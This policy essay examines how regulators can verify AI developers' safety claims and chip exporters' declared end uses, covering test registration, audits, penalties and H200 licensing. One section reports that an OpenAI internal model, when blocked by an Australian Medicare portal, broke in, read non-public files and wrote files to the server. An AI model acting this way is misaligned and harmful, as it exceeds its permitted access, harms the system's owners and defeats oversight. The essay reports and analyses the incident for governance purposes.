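Repeating an existing test of a frontier AI model can be cheap, but building a new one can take months. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range. A strict standard is easier to justify once a government has paid for the tests and made them available to every developer.

### Five tests and one reported pass

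Selective reporting can make a good test much less informative. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, and a test passes 20% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. Among 100,000 models, 1,000 are dangerous. If every developer runs the test once, 200 dangerous models and 94,050 safe ones pass. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is

200 / (200 + 94,050) ≈ 0.21%

Now suppose each developer may run five independent tests and report only a pass. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so 672 of the 1,000 dangerous models get at least one pass. Nearly all of the 99,000 safe models do too. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous becomes

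672 / (672 + 99,000) ≈ 0.67%

A reviewer who doesn't know about the other tests will believe the risk is 0.21% when it is three times as high, about 0.63%. In the earlier approval-threshold example, where a disaster would cost $100 billion and the benefits are $2 billion, she would approve the model at either figure. If the disaster would cost $400 billion, the cut-off would drop to about 0.5%, and selective reporting would lead her to approve a model she should refuse.

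Advance registration fixes this by requiring the developer to tell the reviewer about every test before running it and to report every result. The reviewer can then also use the number of passes as evidence.

| What the reviewer learns | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test result | 1% |
| The only test was a pass | 0.21% |
| At least one of five tests was a pass | 0.67% |
| Five registered tests, one pass | 99.3% |
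| Five registered tests, four passes | 0.03% |
| Five registered tests, five passes | 0.0004% |

Without registration, a developer whose model failed four tests out of five could submit the same report as one whose model passed them all. Registration also helps honest developers. A safe model has about a 20% chance of failing exactly one of the five tests. If it does, the reviewer will still think it safer than a model with a single pass and no other results.

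The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Five versions of one test may share a flaw that lets the same dangerous model through every time. Extra attempts would then help neither the developer nor the reviewer much.

Drug companies' antidepressant trials show how much selection can distort the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared medical journals with the FDA's files, which included trials that the companies had registered with the agency but never published. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive.

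AI companies have similar opportunities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. That ranking measures which answers users prefer, not whether a model is dangerous, but a developer could select safety results the same way.

### What a registration should contain

A useful registration would identify the exact model version and its safeguards, and fix the tasks, number of attempts, token budget and scoring rules before testing. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so a developer that could choose that rule after seeing the answers could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. The reviewer would count a registered test with no result as a failure unless the developer had a good explanation.

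Developers can't register every test, because they test unfinished models constantly during training. They could register only the final tests and keep a log of the earlier ones. But a developer could still run a final test privately first and register it only once it knew the model would pass.

The reviewer's best defence against rehearsal is a test that the developer hasn't seen. In the example, a model with one selected pass has a 0.67% chance of being dangerous. If it then passes an independent test that the reviewer runs, the chance falls to about 0.14%, which is lower than after a single honest pass.

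### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's dealings with the FAA over the 737 MAX airliner show how an honest error can become an omission. The main record of those dealings is the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in January 2021 as part of an agreement with the Justice Department, which resolved a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, and its technical pilots described it that way to the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the full range of flying speeds. Boeing's chief technical pilot learned of the change while using a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

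According to the statement of facts, the two men then hid the change from the training group. The group removed MCAS from its final report, published in July 2017, and airline manuals and training materials also left it out. Pilots of the older 737 could qualify for the new one with a computer course. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, so the company had a financial interest in avoiding that requirement.

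MCAS activated on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 and on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. The training group learned only after the first crash that Boeing had extended MCAS.

Other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to the FAA staff who judge whether a design is airworthy, so one part of the agency had information that another part needed. A jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing's agreement bound the company and did not establish his guilt.

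The training group might not have found the change even with more flight tests, because it didn't know what to look for. It would have found the change in Boeing's internal messages and simulator records, or by talking to the FAA's own airworthiness staff. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and to report later changes.

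### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's notice to Australia in September 2026 came late, but its main technical claims appear to have been accurate. In June, the company had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, blocked some of the model's requests, the model broke in and read non-public files. In the transcript *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to a server, and that there was no evidence the incident had affected any individual.

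The government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from these messages.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
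| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's signals-intelligence service and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

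OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the incident to tell Australia, and the agency took more than five days after the email to close the portal. Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI could have raised the incident directly then, though nothing public shows that Altman knew about it at the time.

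OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its security team had found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and many suspicious records in a search that large may turn out to be harmless. But the company could have sent a provisional warning, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

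The email was fairly frank. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read internal files and had created a small test file. But Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said such notices must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had fallen short. The Insider reported his remarks in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

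The government's early account also needed correcting. Marles said in September that the model's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and according to the later timeline, the model had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without the agency's agreement, so the public could not count on the government for prompt disclosure either.

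A reviewer deciding whether OpenAI could release its next model would have wanted to know that one of the company's internal models had broken into a government website. OpenAI gave notice 12 weeks after the break-in, and apparently didn't know about it for up to eight of those weeks. A duty to report incidents within days of discovery doesn't cover those a company hasn't looked for, and may even reward it for not looking. The rules would also need to require companies to monitor their internal models and keep records that reviewers can inspect.

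### Rivals, investors and other informants

Reviewers can learn about problems from people outside the developer, but many of those people have interests too. A rival developer gains if officials delay the model's launch. An investor may own shares in that rival, while a customer who depends on the model may understate its dangers. An intelligence service may have good information but refuse to reveal its source.

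A claim from an informant with a stake in the decision is still evidence, but it is weaker than the same claim from a neutral source. Suppose 1% of models have a serious safeguard bypass that the developer has missed, and a neutral researcher would report a bypass in 90% of the models that have one and 1% of those that don't. After such a report, the chance that the bypass is real is about 48%. If a rival would also report a bypass in 90% of the models that have one, but in 30% of those that don't, the chance after its report is only about 3%.

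Replication can make the rival's report useful. If government testers can reproduce 95% of real bypasses and mistakenly confirm 2% of false ones, a successful replication raises the chance that the reported bypass is real from 3% to about 59%. The reviewer would then have good reason to act quickly, and her evidence would come mainly from her own testers.

The developer should also have a chance to respond, because it may know that it has already fixed the flaw or that the informant changed the product's settings. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can learn the truth from biased parties if they have opposing interests and each can prove what it knows. A developer that receives only a vague warning, as Anthropic says it did in June, can't prove anything about it. In a real emergency, a reviewer could restrict a model first and hear the developer's response within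 days.

American drug law has a precedent for handling claims from rivals. Makers of brand-name drugs often petitioned the FDA to look into supposed dangers of generic versions, and these petitions could keep a competitor off the market. In 2007, Congress barred the agency from delaying approval of a generic drug because of such a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must certify that they have included the information they know of that is unfavourable to their petition, and disclose when they learned the facts and who is paying them. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA granted only about 8% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015.

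An AI reviewer could ask informants for the same certificate and complete records of their tests. Most such claims fail, but she should not ignore them, because one that succeeds may expose a danger that the developer missed.

### What each remedy detects

Scott Singer and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. A reviewer would need several kinds of check, because each exposes different problems.

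| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct government access to the model | False claims about its abilities or safeguards | Past incidents and earlier failed tests |
| Repeat tests | Lucky or selected passes, and informants' claims that don't hold up | A flaw in the test itself |
| Inspection of records | Unreported tests and incidents, and when staff knew of them | Anything the company didn't record |
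| Outside auditors | Controls that don't work as the company says | Problems outside the audit's scope, or ones the auditor has a reason to overlook |
| Whistleblower channels | Deliberate concealment and pressure on staff | Problems that no employee has noticed |
| Duties to correct | Earlier statements that the company now knows are wrong | Errors that the company hasn't found or won't admit |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, though they make companies more careful | Misconduct that nobody discovers |

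Australia would have learned little about the Medicare incident from direct access to the model unless testers had recreated the same task. Records of the model's activity would have shown the incident, but such records are hard to inspect because there are so many of them. OpenAI had to search billions of runs. The reviewer could ask the company to search for particular kinds of behaviour and then check a random sample herself.

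Whistleblowers can tell reviewers where to look. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on their reports. An engineer with other duties who discovered a concealed test would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

### Auditors and the White House Accord

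On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, although WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

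The accord's wording leaves the companies in charge of much of the audit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment that the auditor will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company designed a weak control, the auditor could truthfully confirm that it operates as intended. The auditor will report to the board committee, and the quoted commitments don't include sending the findings to the government or publishing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and that the government will not appoint a common auditor.

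CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement issued after officials met the companies on 3 December. According to the statement, the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, though they could use that time to help write them.

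Supporters see the accord as a compromise that leaves room for innovation, including better safety methods. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California made that argument to WBOI, but his colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. The accord could give boards information they would not otherwise get, but government reviewers gain little from it unless they can read the audits and question the auditors.

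An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Repeat checks may work less well for AI controls, which are harder to measure than factory pollution. But the experiment provides some evidence for Anthropic's suggestion, which the accord doesn't adopt, that agencies assign evaluators at random.

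### Duties to correct and penalties

US export rules contain one of the clearest duties to correct earlier statements. An exporter must not make false or misleading statements to the Bureau of Industry and Security or conceal important facts. Because the rules treat its statements as continuing, it must notify the Bureau in writing if the facts or its intentions change. The same rules apply to a false declaration about who will use a chip. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau can also bar a company from exporting.

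Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, or for refusing access for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The state's deadlines for reporting incidents probably would not have covered the Medicare break-in, because the law counts an incident as critical mainly if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more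 likely.

In the United States, a developer that lies during a review can be prosecuted even if the review is voluntary. A general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would find the statute harder to use against a developer that didn't mention a test nobody had asked about. An agency can narrow that gap by asking directly for all test results and known incidents, and having a senior employee sign the answer.

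A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company gains. If a false report would earn a developer $50 million by speeding up a launch and has a 20% chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed $250 million. A single California penalty would be far too small, but the European maximum would be $600 million for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion. Better inspection allows smaller fines. If the chance of discovery in this example rose to 50%, the fine would only have to exceed $100 million.

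Heavy penalties can also make companies slower to admit mistakes. Australia has to weigh this risk as it prepares its new law. In November 2026, less than a year after setting aside its proposal for mandatory guardrails, the government announced that it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluations, with "significant penalties" for those that don't comply. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't define "rapidly".

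A parliamentary committee had recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how enforcers may use information that a company volunteers about unauthorised activity. Such protections encourage early reports, but if they are too broad, a company could escape punishment for recklessness by confessing quickly. Parliament could avoid this by protecting only prompt and complete reports and letting enforcers use evidence they find independently. The government's review of the Medicare incident separately recommended exploring similar protections. The government accepted that recommendation, but its November announcement didn't mention the protections.

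## Chip export licences to China and the problem of declared end use

A company that wants to export AI chips to China must tell the US government who will receive them and what they will be used for (the end use). Officials can't confirm the end use by testing the chips, and an honest buyer can still change its plans after delivery. The Commerce Department has published its conditions for some of these licences, and Congress has released many of the licensing decisions, so chip licensing is the best-documented export review in AI.

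### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China without a licence. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring one, which stopped sales, and in July it assured Nvidia that it would approve the applications. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the restriction had served as "a negotiating chip" in trade talks. If so, proving that its buyers were harmless would have done little to help Nvidia win its licences.

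The H20 also led to a dispute about end use. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited reports that Tencent had used H20s to train a large model. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he said the training probably needed more than 200 million billion operations per second. US rules would class a cluster that powerful as a supercomputer and restrict its use, even though each chip in it is weak enough to export.

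In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports the administration's argument that these sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and discourage rivals such as Huawei from catching up. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which Moolenaar asked for the evidence and said that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories. Both sides were arguing about incremental risk, since an H200 adds less to a Chinese buyer's capabilities if Huawei can soon supply a similar chip.

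Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made an argument closer to the capability theory. They pointed out that the 2018 export law aims to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", as quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*.

The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* calls it debatable whether the law behind the tariff allows this if the real purpose is to charge for exports. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve the sales it reviews.

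### One application, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets the conditions for a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Applications that meet them get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

Nvidia must first show that the chip is weak enough. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, well below the limit of 21,000. There is also a limit on how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory.

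Nvidia then names the buyer and certifies that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It must describe the security of the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list any customers from China, Russia or six other countries who will rent the chips remotely. Nvidia has to get much of this information from the buyer. The rule also lets it verify some of the buyer's promises "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which can mean relying on the buyer's own assurances.

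Commerce sends the application to the State, Energy and Defense departments, which have 30 days to respond and can compare the application with intelligence about the buyer. If the agencies disagree, the president decides, and he had already announced that he wanted H200 sales to go ahead.

For each chip, the rule also limits exports to China to half the computing power supplied to American customers. If Americans had bought 2 million H200s, Nvidia could send China up to 1 million. The limit protects American supply but doesn't affect what Chinese buyers do with their chips.

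Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory selects and tests a sample of the chips. The rule sets no minimum number of inspections after delivery, so the Bureau decides which checks to make. American officers need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer in China. Under a policy described in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the Bureau considers blacklisting companies whose government prevents such visits.

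| Fact the reviewer needs | Who supplies it | How officials can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's performance | Exporter | Laboratory tests |
| Share of supply going to China | Exporter | Sales and customs records |
| Buyer's identity and owners | Exporter and buyer | Company registers, visits and intelligence |
| Absence of military use | Exporter, relying partly on the buyer | Mostly intelligence |
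| Buyer's remote customers | Buyer, through the exporter | The buyer's own records |
| Chips' location after delivery | Buyer | Visits or signals from the chips |

### What Commerce approved and what shipped

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%.

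Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia could sell about 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could sell about as many to Didi and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure suggests that officials set a standard ceiling for each pair of supplier and buyer instead of working out how many chips each declared use required.

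Of the approved chips, 272,000 (31%) were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon had briefly listed the other three in February, and it listed them again in June. Tencent's 150,000 chips make up 17% of all approved chips.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious national security review. Commerce said it had followed the January rule. That rule excludes any "military end user", a term that export regulations define separately from the Pentagon's list, so officials could approve sales to Tencent without necessarily breaking the rule. But in its answer, Commerce didn't explain how officials decided that Tencent was not a military end user.

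The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, also doubted that officials had checked whether some buyers were real. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) quotes him calling Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms named in Nvidia's applications, "fake companies", and says that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both firms' addresses. Mast did not claim to know whether Commerce had approved sales through them.

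Approved chips did not always reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped as of May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of revenue from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. In November, it told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments there, including those Washington had approved.

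### Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is about where its chips went and who used them. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025.

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia added Megaspeed to an internal list of companies it won't supply, and the Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

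So far, the official finding is narrower than the allegation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce can list a company without proving that it diverted anything, and the criminal investigation was still open.

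Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips. A reliable inventory could rebut the allegation that the chips went to China, but it would not show which customers had used them. If Chinese companies had rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, lawyers could disagree about whether Megaspeed had broken any rule.

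Critics also asked why the listing took so long. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Bessent asking whether Nvidia knew its client and whether it had sold to "pass-through shell companies".

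Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the listed companies, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. By May, Commerce had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba itself. The decisions are compatible if officials learned about Apex later or trusted Alibaba's own data centres more. However, a reviewer who looks only at the company named on an application could miss such a connection.

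Companies can also get around a blacklist by creating new subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau issued a rule that automatically extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau suspended the rule two months later, after trade negotiations with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

Estimates of how many chips smugglers take to China vary widely. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in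 2024 (middle estimate 140,000). It also reported that the Bureau had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in a data centre abroad. The rule Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 restricts this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s.

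The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering it. That would give the company 7,000 chips for separate jobs, but it could not combine them to train one large model.

Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. They must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later rents them to restricted customers. Data centres that already rent to such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a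 licence.

A chip supplier must rely on what a data centre tells it about customers, and the data centre must rely on what those customers say about their owners. A customer may be renting on behalf of someone else. To reduce the risk of diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements.

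The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau now says that an October 2023 rule already banned such rentals to Chinese companies. That claim is harder to believe given the Bureau's May 2025 guidance, which, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treated training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. If all such rentals were already illegal, the Bureau had no need to tell companies to look for signs of a forbidden use.

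### Chip bills in Congress

Congress may replace some of these case-by-case judgements with fixed rules. As introduced in December 2025, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required that Congress be notified of adversaries' purchases of chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In November 2026 lawmakers circulated a version that would bar Chinese customers for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. With a ban, officials would no longer have to judge whether a Chinese buyer's declared use was true, but harmless sales would also be blocked.

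The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Lawmakers considered parts of both bills, along with two others, before congressional leaders agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence package.

### Location checks and identity checks

Nvidia has already announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. One way to do this is to send a chip a coded request that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply over fibre arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China.

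The method doesn't show whether a slow reply comes from a distant chip or a congested network. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, although a missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit. Governments can compare the chip count with other physical evidence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If a company claimed to be running 10,000 H200s, the chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts at full load, so much lower power use would suggest that some were idle or elsewhere.

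A reviewer who wants to control both the chips and their use needs both location and identity checks. A location check can expose smuggling, but a chip that stays in Malaysia will pass even if its only user is in Beijing. To find that user, the data centre's operator has to check customers' identities and owners. These checks can expose a forbidden rental, but a customer can defeat them with a shell company or someone else's account.

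### Weights and remote users

Model weights are much harder to track than chips. A data centre's operators can notice when a chip is stolen because it is missing from their inventory, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy can also run on Chinese hardware that doesn't respond to location checks.

The January chip rule is nevertheless meant to control weights. If a Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. Alibaba rents out computing power and regularly publishes its models' weights. Read literally, the condition would seem to stop Alibaba from publishing a model trained on its licensed H200s. The Bureau could notice a public release but would have little chance of detecting a private copy.

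When a model stays on its developer's servers, identity checks matter more than location checks, because the servers' location doesn't reveal where the users are. Users can disguise their location, and a passport or company registration shows only who opened an account, not who uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers.

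Errors also do more harm with models than with chips. If smugglers divert 5% of a shipment of chips, the recipient gets only 5% of the shipment's computing power. But if 5% of barred users get past a model's identity check, each can use the model's full abilities, within any limits on the account. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without those limits.

Identity checks are therefore most useful in a limited release, like that of Mythos 5 in June, because officials can require each organisation on the list to control its employees' access. A reviewer who approves a public release should assume that some barred users will gain access, and ask whether the model's safeguards would still work against them.

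## How far reviewers and courts should defer

Like chip licensing, the review of an AI model depends on people trusting each other's claims. The reviewer can't repeat every test the developer ran and may depend on another agency's intelligence. A judge who hears a complaint about the reviewer's decision usually knows less about the model than anyone else involved. Both the reviewer and the judge have to decide which claims to accept without checking them.

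### Relying on the developer's tests

The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. This saves the agency time, and the employees know the design better than a government inspector would, but they are judging their own employer's aircraft.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate safety findings to manufacturers' employees, but it added protections. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and bars their managers from interfering with their work. For critical features of an airliner, the agency can't delegate certain findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also delegates less to a company with a poor record. It stopped letting Boeing issue final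 certificates for individual 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between.

A government reviewer could reasonably rely on a developer's tests if she had set the tests and the pass mark herself, could question the staff who ran them without their managers present, and could reverse her decision if the results proved wrong. She could not rely on them much when the developer wants to publish the model's weights, because publication can't be reversed.

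The reviewer should also repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer submits 100 results and has misreported 5 of them. If she repeats 10 tests chosen at random, she has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. If she repeats 30, the chance is 84%. But if the developer has misreported only one result, 10 random repeats would find it only 10% of the time, so she should always repeat the few tests on which her decision depends.

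American law also limits how far an agency can defer to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that an agency may take facts and advice from outsiders but can't delegate its decisions to them unless Congress has authorised it to. Congress gave the FAA that authority. An agency reviewing AI models would need a similar statute before it could let developers certify their own models.

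### When government departments disagree

If the State, Defense or Energy department doesn't answer within 30 days, it counts as having no objection to an export licence. If one of them objects, Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sends the dispute through three lower levels of review before it can reach the president.

| Level | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
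| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the other departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days |
| President | The president | No limit |

A department that loses has five days to appeal to the next level, and a senior official has to approve the appeal. This discourages trivial objections, but a Pentagon engineer with doubts about an export also needs a political appointee willing to back an appeal. The June order against Anthropic did not go through this procedure because Commerce used an is-informed letter.

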